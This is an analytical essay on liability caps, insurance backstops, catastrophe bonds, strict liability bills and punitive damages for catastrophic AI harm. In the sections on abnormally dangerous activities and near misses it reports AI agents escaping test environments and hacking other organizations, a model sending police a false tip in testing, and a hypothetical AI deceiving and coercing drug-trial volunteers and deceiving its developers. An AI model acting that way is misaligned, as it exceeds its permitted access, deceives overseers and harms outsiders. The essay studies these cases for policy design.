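Critics call the cap a subsidy because reactor owners don't have to insure or pay for losses above it. In 1990 Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell estimated its value by extrapolating the cost of full cover from the premiums insurers charged for limited cover. They put it at about $60 million a year per reactor before 1982, and about $22 million under the rules Congress adopted in 1988. Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes corrected the calculation in 1998, reducing the second figure to about $2.3 million. In 2008 the Congressional Budget Office estimated roughly $600,000, less than 1% of the cost of power from a new plant. Across 95 reactors, and ignoring inflation, the three lower estimates range from $57 million to $2.1 billion a year.

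They differ so much because the answer depends on accidents that have almost never happened. In the simplest version, the yearly subsidy per reactor is

*p* × (*L* − *C*),

where *p* is the yearly chance of an accident that costs the public *L*, and *C* is the cap. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, describes two very different estimates of how often a reactor core would suffer serious damage. A government-commissioned study in 1975 put it at once in 20,000 reactor-years. The premiums that insurers were charging around 1981 implied once in 400. Suppose one such accident in 100 costs the public $100 billion, which is about $84 billion more than today's cap. The subsidy is then about $42,000 a year per reactor on the first estimate and $2.1 million on the second.

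A 1992 review of actual accidents found that the insurers' estimate had been closer to the truth. By then there was enough experience with nuclear power to choose between the estimates, at least for core damage. Nobody has comparable experience of AI catastrophes, and an estimate of what a cap would be worth to an AI developer could easily be wrong by a larger factor.

### Did pooled liability make reactors safer?

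Pooling could make reactor owners less careful, since an owner whose reactor causes an accident pays only about 1% of the second layer. But it also gives owners a reason to watch one another, since each can lose money through the others' carelessness.

Trout (2024) argues in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* that monitoring of nuclear plants has worked. Utilities insure their plants through Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer owned by its policyholders. It requires members to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body that inspects plants and spreads good practice. When one utility ignored the institute's warnings, the institute took its warnings to the utility's board and the federal regulator, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

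American Nuclear Insurers, the pool of insurance companies that writes all the liability policies, also inspects sites and charges more for the worse ones. Trout finds that the pool's surcharges correlate with the regulator's reports and with the institute's safety index, which is normally private.

This is decent evidence that insurers can measure nuclear risk, but weaker evidence that they reduce it. A surcharge that matches the regulator's findings may add little to the regulator's orders. The sums are also small. The average site paid about $1.5 million for its liability policy in 2025, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, so even doubling the premium would be a small expense for a plant that sells hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of power. Nor is there a fleet of American reactors with unlimited liability to compare with. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting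 Company, which sells AI insurance and so would benefit if lawmakers accepted the nuclear analogy, although the company did not fund the research.

Reactor owners also have a strong reason for care apart from liability, because a meltdown destroys their own plant. Arceneaux and colleagues put the cleanup at Three Mile Island at about $973 million, nearly 14 times the cost of the public's claims. If an AI model helps somebody make a biological weapon, the developer's reputation would suffer and a government might shut it down, but the accident itself would not destroy the developer's property. Capping liability is therefore riskier for AI than it was for nuclear power.

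### The terrorism program

Congress created the US Terrorism Risk Insurance Program in 2002 because terrorism cover had become hard to find after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Before the attacks, insurers included terrorism in ordinary commercial policies at no extra charge. The attacks cost them $32.5 billion, and they responded by excluding terrorism or raising prices steeply. Banks and airports still required the cover, so construction projects stopped and airlines could not fly.

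The *2026 TRIP Effectiveness Report*, which the think tank Foundation for Defense of Democracies submitted to the Treasury, explains how the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program works. Insurers must offer terrorism cover. If the government certifies an attack, which it has never done, each insurer pays a first portion of its losses and a share of the rest. The government pays the remainder up to a cap, then recovers money through a surcharge on insurance policies.

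Trout and colleagues call the program a straight subsidy and cite evidence that it has caused moral hazard. An office owner with cheap insurance may hire fewer guards, but the moral hazard is limited because the program insures potential victims, not terrorists. In an AI scheme, the policyholder would be the company whose conduct determines how likely the disaster is.

The better argument for copying the terrorism program is economic. Trout and colleagues warn that an AI catastrophe that caused about $100 billion in direct damage could erase several trillion dollars of output if insurers then withdrew cover from every business that used AI. A backstop already in place might keep insurers in the market. But it would mainly have to protect insurers and the businesses that use AI, which wouldn't require capping what the developer owed.

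### Backstops for AI

Stetler (2025), in *Reinsuring AI*, proposes three tiers. Frontier developers would have to buy private liability insurance, an industry pool would absorb recurring losses short of a catastrophe, and the federal government would reinsure the extreme ones. Developers would have to meet safety conditions that the government could update. The middle tier differs from its counterpart in the nuclear industry, which exists for catastrophes and has never paid a claim. Frequent payouts would provide more information about what goes wrong, but they might also leave the pool with less money when something very large happens, in which case federal reinsurance would have to start at a lower level of losses.

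Trout's 2024 papers treat large but insurable disasters separately from uninsurable ones. For the insurable ones, he proposes making developers liable without proof of fault, letting victims sue only the developer, capping total liability and requiring insurance. Trout points out that a company's assets already limit what it can pay (the judgment-proof problem), so a cap set well above those assets need not encourage carelessness. Combined with compulsory insurance, such a cap would make more money available than unlimited liability does. He doubts that a cap much above $200 billion would make developers any more careful. His argument is sound, but it doesn't support a cap set below what the developer could pay.

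*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes that the government indemnify developers directly for risks too large to insure and charge a fee for each large training run. If experts thought a run had a 0.1% chance of causing a disaster that would cost the government $100 billion, the fee would be $100 million.

The estimates would come from a regular survey of independent experts and the developers. Developers have a reason to understate the danger, so Trout suggests leaving out each company's answers when setting its own fee. He would also pay respondents using a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum, in which they give both their own estimate and a prediction of what others will say. It rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted. Under the right conditions, a respondent who expects others to be honest earns the most by being honest too. The method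 discourages lying but doesn't correct honest mistakes, so if nearly all the experts underestimate a danger, the fee will be too low and nobody will find out until a disaster happens.

The fees would help pay for safety research, with the government topping up private contributions. To set a project's total funding, the formula takes the square root of each contribution, adds the roots and squares the sum. If four developers each gave $1 million to a project, it would receive $16 million, of which the government would supply $12 million. If one developer gave $4 million, the government would add nothing. This favors research that several developers find useful, which each might otherwise leave the others to fund.

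Price-Anderson's indemnity fee is $30 a year per thousand kilowatts of a reactor's heat output, or $90,000 for a reactor of three million kilowatts, before the reductions the law allows. Trout notes that, apart from its effect on the choice of reactor size, the fee gave operators no reason to take care. An AI fee based only on computing power would have the same defect.

Gregory Allen's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (CSIS, 2026) recommends that Congress prepare a federal backstop but introduce it in stages. Officials would first collect data on AI incidents and identify which losses businesses cannot insure, since insurers have begun to exclude AI from ordinary policies. The eventual scheme might have about $500 million of private cover and an industry pool in the low tens of billions, with federal money covering losses beyond both.

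Allen wants the law to define the trigger in advance, including the kind of model failure, the size of the loss and the official who certifies it. He cites the drug company Merck, whose insurers argued that a 2017 cyberattack was an act of war. The dispute, over about $1.4 billion, lasted until January 2024. An AI trigger would be harder to draft. If a person uses advice from two models to make a pathogen, a court would have to decide whether either model had failed.

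The staging is sensible for ordinary losses, but Congress may not learn much from it about catastrophes, because thousands of reports of faulty refunds and deleted files are little help in estimating the chance of an engineered pandemic. Allen also addresses the insurance scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, who expect a private market to develop without federal help. If they are right, he argues, the backstop would never pay and so would cost nothing. That is true only in hindsight, because a promise with a 1% chance each year of costing $80 billion has an expected cost of $800 million a year. Developers benefit from the promise whether or not the disaster happens.

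### Catastrophe bonds

Private investors could take some of this risk instead. *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (Reti and Weil, 2026) proposes AI catastrophe bonds, modeled on those that insurers use for hurricanes and earthquakes. For $100 million of cover, investors put $100 million into a separate company, which holds it in safe assets. The developer pays the investors a yearly sum. If a specified disaster occurs, the money goes toward the damage; otherwise, the investors get it back when the bond ends. Because the money is set aside from the start, victims don't depend on the developer or an insurer staying solvent.

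This form of cover is expensive, however. Reti and Weil assume that investors would expect to lose 2% of their money a year and would want that 2% back plus four to six times as much for taking the risk, so the developer would pay 10% to 14% of the cover each year. Five laboratories each spending $10 million a year could buy $350 million to $500 million of cover between them. Reti and Weil think the market could grow to $3 billion to $5 billion within years. A $19 billion pool funded this way would cost $1.9 billion to $2.7 billion a year.

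Developers that score better on an independent index of safety practices would pay less. Proponents argue that if nobody bought the bonds, this would suggest the risk is higher than developers or regulators assume. It might, but investors could also stay away because they don't understand the trigger, or because an AI disaster would hit their technology shares at the same time. Trout and colleagues note that somebody would still have to assess the risk before investors could price it. Bonds could supplement the private layers, but they are far too small to replace a state backstop.

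### Dividing a $100 billion loss

A hypothetical disaster illustrates the effects of these designs. An AI model causes $100 billion of damage, for which its developer is liable. The developer has $1 billion of insurance and $40 billion in assets. Each scheme also has a $19 billion pool to which five developers, including this one, contribute equally. The table shows who ultimately bears the loss, in billions of dollars.

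| Arrangement | Insurer | All five developers, through the pool or a levy | Responsible developer alone | Taxpayers | Victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No scheme | 1 | 0 | 40 | 0 | 59 |
| Cap at $20 billion | 1 | 19 | 0 | 0 | 80 |
| Cap, and the state pays the rest | 1 | 19 | 0 | 80 | 0 |
| Cap and state payment, with full recoupment | 1 | 99 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The cap by itself makes the victims worse off. They collect $20 billion instead of $41 billion, because the law protects $40 billion of the developer's assets in exchange for a $19 billion pool. This result depends on how much the assets would sell for. A developer's shares and models might be worth little after such a disaster, and lenders with security over its data centers would be paid before the victims. If the assets raised only $10 billion, the victims would collect $11 billion without the scheme and $20 billion with it.

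The cap also weakens the developer's reason to be careful. Suppose a $100 million precaution would remove a 1% chance of the disaster. Without a scheme, the developer risks its $40 billion, an expected loss of $400 million, so the precaution is worth buying. Under the cap, it risks only its $3.8 billion share of the pool, an expected loss of $38 million, which is less than the precaution costs.

The state's payment compensates the victims but does not change the developer's calculation. With full recoupment, the developer's share of the bill rises to $19.8 billion and its expected loss to $198 million, so the precaution is again worth its cost. But the four other developers, who may have done nothing wrong, together pay $79.2 billion.

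Recouping the full amount may also be unrealistic. A levy of $4 billion a year would take 20 years to repay $80 billion without interest, and about 41 years with 4% interest. Taxpayers would bear the risk that the industry shrinks or persuades Congress to forgive the debt.

A backstop doesn't strictly need a cap, because the state could pay only after the responsible developer had run out of money. The insurer and pool would supply $20 billion, the developer would lose the roughly $36 billion it had left after contributing to the pool, and the state would pay the last $44 billion. The victims would be paid in full, and the developer would have as much to lose as it does without a scheme. Its shareholders would lose everything, as normally happens when a company owes more than it has. Trout defends a cap partly because premiums would be prohibitive without one. That is a good reason to limit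 how much insurance a developer must buy, but a legislature can do that without limiting what the developer owes.

### Moral hazard, premiums and inspection

Supporters of a backstop have two replies to the moral hazard objection. The first is that the hazard already exists. Trout and colleagues argue that governments cannot credibly refuse to help after a disaster, so developers already enjoy some free protection. A formal scheme would at least let the state charge for it. This argument is convincing if people expect the state to rescue the developer, but less so if they expect disaster relief for the victims, because relief does not stop them, or the government on their behalf, from pursuing the developer's assets.

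The second reply is that risk-based premiums and inspections can restore the incentive to be careful. This works only if the premiums cover the state's layer. In the example above, a careless developer with a 1% yearly chance of causing the disaster should pay $800 million a year for the state's $80 billion of cover. Halving the risk would cut that to $400 million, so a precaution that did this for $100 million a year would be well worth buying. If only the $1 billion private layer had a risk-based price, the same improvement would save the developer about $5 million a year, too little for a frontier developer to notice.

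It is hard to tell the two developers apart. Inspectors probably cannot say whether a company's risk is 1% or 0.01%, but they may well be able to say that it protects its model weights worse than its competitors do. Trout finds that insurers have priced known dangers reasonably well, even with little data, but have failed badly with those nobody had thought of, such as the effect of pandemic lockdowns on business insurance. Premiums could therefore reward developers for dealing with recognized threats, but would do little about failures that no one expects.

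Insurers' record with inspection is mixed. Nuclear insurers send engineers to a few dozen sites, but cyber insurers have thousands of customers and still rely mainly on what those customers say about their own security. FDD concludes that cyber underwriting has not changed behavior much. Frontier AI, like nuclear power, has few companies to inspect. Trout would therefore require cover with high limits for catastrophic risks alone, preferably from one specialized insurer or a mutual, and would not let a developer meet the requirement through an insurer it alone owns. With no competitors, the insurer could be strict without losing customers.

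But a reactor changes little between inspections, while an AI developer may release several models in a year. Trout and colleagues report that the length of tasks AI agents can complete has been doubling about every four months. Inspectors would need to examine each major training run and release, which would require access that developers have been reluctant to give outsiders.

A private insurer would also be the wrong party to rely on to prevent the largest disasters. If its liability stops at $1 billion, it loses the same amount whether the damage comes to $2 billion or $100 billion, so it has no financial reason to prefer the smaller disaster. The state has a reason because it would pay most of the larger bill. To act on it, the state would need its own inspectors and the power to withdraw cover from a developer that ignored them. Since cover would be compulsory, the state could use that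 power to stop training or release.

For the very worst outcomes, a backstop can offer only inspection and advance fees. Trout concedes that a government would also be unable to pay after an existential catastrophe, and there might be no victims left to compensate or industry left to tax.

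## Strict liability and punitive damages for catastrophic AI harm

Inspections and advance fees are one way to make developers take account of disasters they could never pay for. Some lawmakers, scholars and campaigners would rather rely on the courts. They propose making a developer pay for catastrophic harm even if it took reasonable care, or adding punitive damages for smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse.

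### Abnormally dangerous activities

US courts impose strict liability on activities they consider abnormally dangerous, or "ultrahazardous" in older cases. Blasting is the standard example. Judges often consult the Restatements, summaries of the common law by the American Law Institute, a private body of lawyers and judges. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts* defines an activity as abnormally dangerous if it creates a "foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm" even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and if it is not in common usage. Driving kills many people but is too common to qualify. Many states still use an older list of six factors, under which courts also consider whether the danger outweighs the activity's value to the community.

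Strict liability for dangerous activities exists because negligence law gives careful people no reason to do less of them. Suppose a developer has taken every reasonable precaution, but its new model still has a 1% chance of causing $5 billion of harm. The developer expects to earn $30 million from releasing it. Under negligence law, it would owe nothing for the harm, so it would release the model. Under strict liability, it would expect to pay $50 million, so it would hold the model back. That is the right result if the model is worth only $30 million in total. But if users would also have gained $100 million that the developer could not charge them for, society is worse off without the release.

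The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) argues for treating frontier AI this way. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, compares frontier development to blasting, storing explosives and handling toxic chemicals, and argues that the risk remains high even with safeguards. It adds that victims cannot prove negligence when a few laboratories hold the evidence. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) similarly finds that many laboratories disclose too little about their safety measures and testing. This secrecy is a reason to make developers disclose more or prove that they were careful, but it doesn't show that care is insufficient.

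The best recent evidence of danger is a series of incidents in which AI agents escaped from test environments and hacked other organizations. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that such incidents went from unprecedented to seemingly routine within weeks. The incidents could mean that no amount of care makes the agents safe, or that several companies were careless. The difference could affect whether strict liability applies. In *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990), a federal appeals court refused to apply strict liability to the shipper of a toxic chemical that had leaked from a railroad car, because careful maintenance could have prevented the leak and negligence law was therefore adequate. A developer whose agents escaped through a badly configured test system could make the same argument, but it would have to admit to the bad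 configuration.

Deliberate misuse raises a separate problem, because the person misusing an AI system is not taking reasonable care. In *Perkins v. F.I.E. Corp.* (1985), another federal appeals court held that selling handguns was not ultrahazardous, since the harm depended on what the buyers did with them. But in *Yukon Equipment v. Fireman's Fund* (1978), the Alaska Supreme Court held a company strictly liable for an explosion at its dynamite storage site, even though thieves had set it off on purpose. Releasing a chatbot that someone later misuses looks more like selling a handgun, but if hackers stole a dangerous unreleased model, the developer's position would look more like the dynamite company's.

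Whether frontier AI is in common usage depends on how a court describes the activity. Using AI is plainly common, whereas only about five companies train frontier models. The small number doesn't settle the matter, since the Restatement treats electricity transmission as common even though few companies run power lines. (One reason for the test is that drivers expose each other to much the same danger, which is less true of a developer and the public.)

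Calo therefore seems right to doubt that courts will impose strict liability on AI developers under current law, at least for released models. He told Axios that negligence law can still push companies to improve their testing and controls, as it has in computer security.

### The Future of Life Institute's model bill

A legislature can settle the question by statute. Tsalidis (2026), in *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, offers state lawmakers a model bill, which the institute published in July, declaring the development, training and release of frontier models abnormally dangerous. Developers would be strictly liable if a model caused any of the following:

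- at least 100 deaths
- substantial injury or illness to at least 500 people
- more than $1 billion in property damage
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure

The deaths or injuries can come from one event or accumulate over 12 months across all of a developer's models. A company whose chatbots contributed to 100 separate suicides in a year would therefore have caused a "catastrophic harm", which is not what most people mean by the term. The infrastructure test has no numerical threshold, so a court would have to decide how long a blackout must last to count.

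The bill applies to companies that have used more than 10^26 computing operations in a training run. The model must also be able to perform at least two kinds of cognitive task and to cause harm on the scale above. Victims could usually prove the last point by showing that the model had already caused such harm.

Liability extends along what the bill calls the chain of development. If one frontier developer builds a base model, a second retrains it and the result causes a disaster, the victims can collect the full damages from either. The one that pays can then recover a share from the other, in proportion to how much each contributed. This protects victims if one developer goes bankrupt, but the other may bear the whole loss. If the damage is $3 billion and the first developer's share is 20%, it has a $2.4 billion claim against the second after paying the victims, which may be worthless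 if the second is bankrupt.

Businesses that only use or resell a model are exempt, as are cloud providers, universities and ordinary users, though other laws still apply to them. The exemption also covers a startup that removes the safeguards from a published model, because it has never done a training run large enough to make it a frontier developer. Victims could sue the startup for negligence, but the company that published the model would bear the strict liability.

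That company would be liable under a special rule for open weights. A developer that releases a model's weights, so that anyone can download and change it, is strictly liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes that the model or its descendants cause within five years of release. This is in some ways milder than the general rule, which has no such time limit and doesn't mention foreseeability. The bill also applies the open-weight rule to "high-capability" models, a term it never defines.

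Frontier developers often use contracts to pass liability to the businesses that buy access to their models. The bill would void any term that requires someone other than a frontier developer to indemnify a frontier developer for liability under the act. The aim is reasonable, because a small business can do little to make the underlying model safer. Read literally, though, the clause also covers liability insurance, in which an insurer agrees to indemnify the developer. A court would probably not read it that way, given the bill's stated purpose, but a sentence exempting insurers would remove the doubt.

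The bill neither requires developers to carry insurance nor provides for punitive damages. It gives victims six years to sue after discovering an injury and lets the state attorney general seek civil penalties of up to $5 million per violation, with no limit for attacks on infrastructure. A companion bill, the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (Tsalidis, 2026), would classify frontier models as products and their developers as manufacturers, but victims would still have to prove a defect.

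### 300 deaths under three rules

Suppose a developer skips a standard safety test and releases a model that gives a user step-by-step instructions for making nerve gas. The user kills 300 people, and a court values each death at $10 million, for a total of $3 billion. The developer was careless but not reckless, and had published the documents SB 3444 required.

Under ordinary negligence law, the families have to show that a reasonable developer would have run the test, that the test would have led it to fix the model, and that the attack would have failed without the model's help. They also have to persuade the court that the developer owed them a duty of care. Their case is stronger than the victim's in Ramakrishnan's programming example, because this model helped with the attack itself. If they succeed on every point, the developer owes $3 billion.

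SB 3444 would have reduced that to nothing for a developer that was careless but not reckless. Under the Future of Life Institute's bill, the developer would owe the full $3 billion, and the families wouldn't have to prove carelessness. The table shows what the developer would owe if the families can prove that the model caused the deaths and the court finds a duty where negligence law requires one.

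| The developer's conduct | Ordinary negligence law | SB 3444 | Future of Life Institute bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable care | Nothing | Nothing | $3 billion |
| Carelessness | $3 billion | Nothing | $3 billion |
| Recklessness | $3 billion | $3 billion | $3 billion |

The two bills use nearly the same thresholds for harm and for computing, though SB 3444 counts the seriously injured as well as the dead toward its threshold of 100 victims. If the stranger had killed 60 people, neither bill would apply and the families would have to rely on negligence law. At 300 deaths, SB 3444 would bar a claim the families would otherwise have, and the institute's bill would remove most of the obstacles to that claim. The institute's bill would also make the developer pay if the stranger had used an ordinary bomb, a case SB 3444 leaves to existing law.

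Causation remains an obstacle even under strict liability. The institute's bill bars developers from arguing that a model acted autonomously or unexpectedly, but it doesn't address the argument that a human criminal was the real cause. The institute clearly wants to cover such cases, since its summary gives help with a bioweapon as an example. The bill should probably rule out that argument too.

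Liability also depends on what the stranger could have done alone. If the model raised the attack's chance of success from 10% to 50%, then four in five successful attacks would not have happened without it, and a court could find that the model more likely than not caused the deaths. If it raised the chance from 40% to 60%, the figure is only one in three, and the families would usually collect nothing, even though the model made the attack much more likely. Awarding damages in proportion to the probability that the model caused the deaths, as Herbosch suggests for cases of lost chances, would give them $1 billion.

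### How far the other measures go

Most other bills fall somewhere between negligence law and the institute's proposal. The narrowest, from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy, concerns hacking. It would make developers liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking abilities, according to The Next Web's *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear, Bloomberg says* (2026). When Hawley announced the bill, Roll Call described it as covering "reckless design" by developers and "reckless deployment" by users. Recklessness is a different standard, because a developer that overlooked an obvious safeguard would have failed to set reasonable limits but might not have been reckless.

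Graham (2026) reports in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* that the liability would be criminal as well as civil. Under current law, intent is hard to prove because no employee told the agents to break into computers. Elimu Kajunju, a privacy and cybersecurity lawyer, told Johnson that this excuse stops working after several such incidents, because the company then knows what its models can do. That knowledge would help to prove recklessness, but it would not prove that the company knew a particular break-in was happening.

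The AI LEAD Act, which Hawley and Senator Dick Durbin introduced in September 2025, is much broader. It would treat AI systems of every size as products and let individuals, state attorneys general and the US attorney general sue in federal court. The Drug and Device Law Blog (2025) lists four kinds of claim: negligent design, negligent failure to warn, breach of an express warranty, and strict liability for an unreasonably dangerous defect. Even for strict liability, the victim must first prove a defect, usually by showing that a safer design was available. That is difficult when nobody knows how to build a frontier model that reliably refuses dangerous requests. Both the act and a draft that Senator Marsha Blackburn released in March 2026 make an exception to this requirement for "manifestly unreasonable" designs, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping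 Changes to AI Liability* (2026). The exception is likely to cover few designs.

Under the AI LEAD Act, a business that deploys an AI system can also be liable in the developer's place if the developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's summary of the bill, *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*. Victims would then have somebody to sue, but it might be a hospital that had no way of knowing about the system's flaw. The institute's bill exempts the hospital, which leaves victims with nobody else to sue if the developer cannot pay. The AI LEAD Act's rule seems fair for a large company that chose a cheap model from an unreachable developer, but hard to defend for a small clinic.

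The European Union's new Product Liability Directive resembles the AI LEAD Act but is already law. It applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026, and expressly includes software and AI. Victims must prove a defect but not fault. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or causation if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. A third party's contribution to the harm doesn't reduce what the manufacturer owes the victim, which would help families in the nerve gas case. The 1985 rules let countries cap a manufacturer's total liability for injuries from identical defective products, at no less than €70 million, and the new directive abolishes that option. However, a manufacturer may escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. This could be a large exception for AI, though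 national law can remove it.

Representative Lori Trahan's draft goes further, because it would make developers liable for harm even if they took reasonable care. Its full name is the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct Act (Targeted News Service, *Trahan Unveils CLAIM Act Discussion Draft to Hold AI Developers Accountable*, 2026). It concerns harm by AI agents and would make it easier for third parties to sue, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). It would suit a case where an agent hacks a hospital on its own better than one where a model gives a murderer advice.

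Strict liability for AI agents would resemble a rule that already applies to employers. Ohm told the Senate that the reports on OpenAI's hacks would read like a criminal indictment if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee". The comparison also applies to civil liability, because an employer generally pays for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, however carefully it hired and supervised them. Under negligence law alone, a company that replaces an employee with an agent may escape liability for the same conduct.

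A similar Rhode Island bill from 2025, S 358, would make developers liable to people who never used a model if the model did something that would be a tort had a person done it. A New York bill from the same year, S 5668, would stop companies that run chatbots from disclaiming responsibility for harmful answers.

### Innovation, competition and open models

Opponents of stricter liability in Congress mostly argue that it would slow American companies down. At Hawley's hearing in September, his Republican colleagues Rick Scott and Joni Ernst stressed the need to keep up with China, according to Roll Call.

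Liability limited to catastrophes should cost developers little if catastrophes are as unlikely as opponents assume. A developer with a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing a $10 billion disaster would expect to pay an average of $1 million a year, which is trivial for a frontier laboratory. The expected cost is large only if the risk is large, and in that case the rule is meant to slow developers down somewhat. Mistaken verdicts are a better reason to worry. A jury that wanted to compensate 300 grieving families might blame a model that had added little to what the killer already knew, and under strict liability the developer could not defend itself by proving it had been careful. The institute's loose definition of catastrophe would give juries more chances to make that mistake.

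The worry about China depends partly on enforcement. The institute's bill covers foreign developers whose models are available in the state, but a state court may have no way to collect from a company in Beijing. American companies would then face a liability that their rivals could ignore. The AI LEAD Act would require foreign developers to appoint an agent in the United States to receive lawsuits before offering their systems there. That would make it easier to sue them, but they might still have no American assets to pay with.

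Open models are the hardest case. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer watch for misuse, fix flaws or shut the model down, as it could on its own servers, and it may earn nothing from the people who use them. If somebody removes the safeguards, which is easy to foresee, the developer could still owe billions of dollars four years later. Many developers would stop publishing frontier weights rather than accept that risk. Supporters of the institute's bill can reply that developers should have to think hardest before a release they can't reverse. This is persuasive for models that could help with a mass-casualty weapon, but developers can rarely be sure which models those are, so researchers and small businesses would lose access to many others too. The EU directive, by contrast, exempts free and open-source software that its makers supply outside any commercial activity.

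### The judgment-proof problem

None of these rules can make a company pay money it doesn't have. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, argued in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) that a company unable to pay for all the harm it might do takes too little care, does too much of the dangerous activity and buys too little insurance.

If a developer worth $50 billion could spend $2 billion to cut the chance of a $500 billion disaster from 1% to 0.5%, the expected harm would fall by $2.5 billion, so society would gain from the precaution. But the developer cannot lose more than $50 billion. Even under strict liability, its expected loss would fall by only $250 million, so it would have no financial reason to spend the $2 billion. With liability capped at $1 billion, its expected loss would fall by only $5 million.

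The developer would skip this precaution with or without the cap, but the cap would discourage cheaper ones, such as a $100 million measure that reduced the risk by the same amount.

Strict liability can also encourage less care than negligence law in this situation. Under negligence law, a developer that takes the precaution owes nothing even if the disaster happens anyway, so the precaution saves it the full 1% of $50 billion, or $0.5 billion. That is twice what it saves under strict liability. If the precaution cost $400 million, the developer would take it under negligence law and skip it under strict liability. This assumes that courts can tell a careful developer from a careless one, which is doubtful for frontier AI. The result is still awkward for a bill that applies strict liability only to disasters, some of which would be far too large for the developer to pay for.

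### Would compulsory insurance help?

In theory, compulsory insurance solves the problem. If the developer had to insure the whole $500 billion at a price that matched its risk, its premium would be about $5 billion. Spending $2 billion on the precaution would halve that premium, saving the developer about $2.5 billion.

No private insurer could sell that policy. Suppose the market could provide at most $20 billion of cover on top of the developer's own $50 billion. The precaution would save the developer at most $350 million. The insurer would also have to notice the precaution and lower the premium, or moral hazard would cancel even that benefit.

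In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), the law professor Daniel Schwarcz and the cybersecurity scholar Josephine Wolff argue that the poor record of cyber insurance suggests insurers might not notice. Liability itself is part of the problem. In earlier work with Daniel Woods, they found that companies often have lawyers direct breach investigations and avoid written reports, so that plaintiffs cannot use the findings. As a result, insurers learn less from each breach than they could.

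This objection is strong against using insurance as a substitute for safety regulation, but weaker against requiring insurance at all, because even an insurer that knows nothing about AI can pay victims. If the developer in the nerve gas case had to carry $20 billion of cover, the 300 families would have a reliable source for their $3 billion, whether or not the premium had made the developer more careful.

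### Charging for near misses

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Weil proposes a different answer to the judgment-proof problem. Courts would charge developers for the risk of a catastrophe too large to pay for when something smaller goes wrong and the company can still pay. In one of his examples, an AI system running a trial of a risky drug cannot recruit enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part. The injured participants could receive ordinary compensation, but a system that behaves this way might have done something far worse, and the developer risked everyone else's safety too.

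In its simplest form, the punitive award is

*D* = (*p* × *L*) / *q*,

where *p* is the chance of the catastrophe, *L* is the harm it would do, and *q* is the chance of a smaller incident for which victims can collect damages. Suppose a model has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a $10 trillion loss, which amounts to $10 million of expected harm. If a warning incident has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening, each such incident must carry $10 billion of punitive damages. The developer then expects to pay $10 billion × 1/1,000 = $10 million, exactly the harm that ordinary damages would miss.

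The extra charge for each warning incident is small when incidents are frequent, but it can exceed what the developer is worth when they are rare. A developer that expected 20 incidents would owe an extra $500,000 for each. If the chance of an incident were one in 10,000, the award would be $100 billion, and a developer worth $50 billion would be judgment-proof again. The same problem arises with the most extreme outcomes. If eight billion lives are valued at $10 million each, a one-in-a-million chance of human extinction represents $80 billion of expected harm. With a one-in-1,000 chance of a warning incident, the award would be $80 trillion.

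A developer might try to avoid punitive damages by preventing the warning incidents without reducing the underlying danger. For example, it could train a model not to deceive trial volunteers while leaving it just as willing to deceive its developers. Weil would put most of these damages on the incidents that most resemble the feared catastrophe, where the precautions that would have prevented the incident would also do the most to prevent the catastrophe. This is sensible, but a court would have to judge which incidents those are. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and Anthropic's models sent the police a false tip during testing, according to The Next Web. Experts could disagree completely about whether either incident is evidence about the chance of a catastrophe.

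The court would also have to estimate the chance of catastrophe, and punitive damages would rise in direct proportion to that estimate. If the plaintiff's expert puts the chance at one in 10,000 instead of one in a million, a $10 billion award becomes $1 trillion. The developer's own research would be among the best evidence, so punitive damages could discourage companies from investigating their models, a concern Ramakrishnan (2026) raises about liability. Strict liability alone has less of this drawback, because victims can win without showing what the developer knew.

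Current law is a further obstacle. Courts normally reserve punitive damages for malice or recklessness, and Weil would have to persuade them, or a legislature, to drop that requirement. Many states, including California and New York, forbid insurers to cover punitive damages, so compulsory insurance would not guarantee payment there. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court held that punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation will rarely be constitutional. If an incident did $50 million of harm, that limit would allow a punitive award of about $450 million. The developer would then expect to pay $450,000 for a risk that costs the public $10 million.

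Weil's supporters have one helpful precedent, *TXO v. Alliance* (1993), in which the Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages on top of $19,000 in compensation, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done much more harm than it did. But that defendant had acted in bad faith, and the harm it risked was in the millions of dollars, not trillions. A legislature could try to avoid the constitutional limit by charging developers a fee for the risk instead of punishing them. The state could then collect the fee before the model's release, as in Trout's indemnity scheme, rather than after an accident. However, an accident provides some evidence about the risk, whereas a fee set in advance depends almost entirely on experts' guesses.

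## What it means for a risk to be uninsurable

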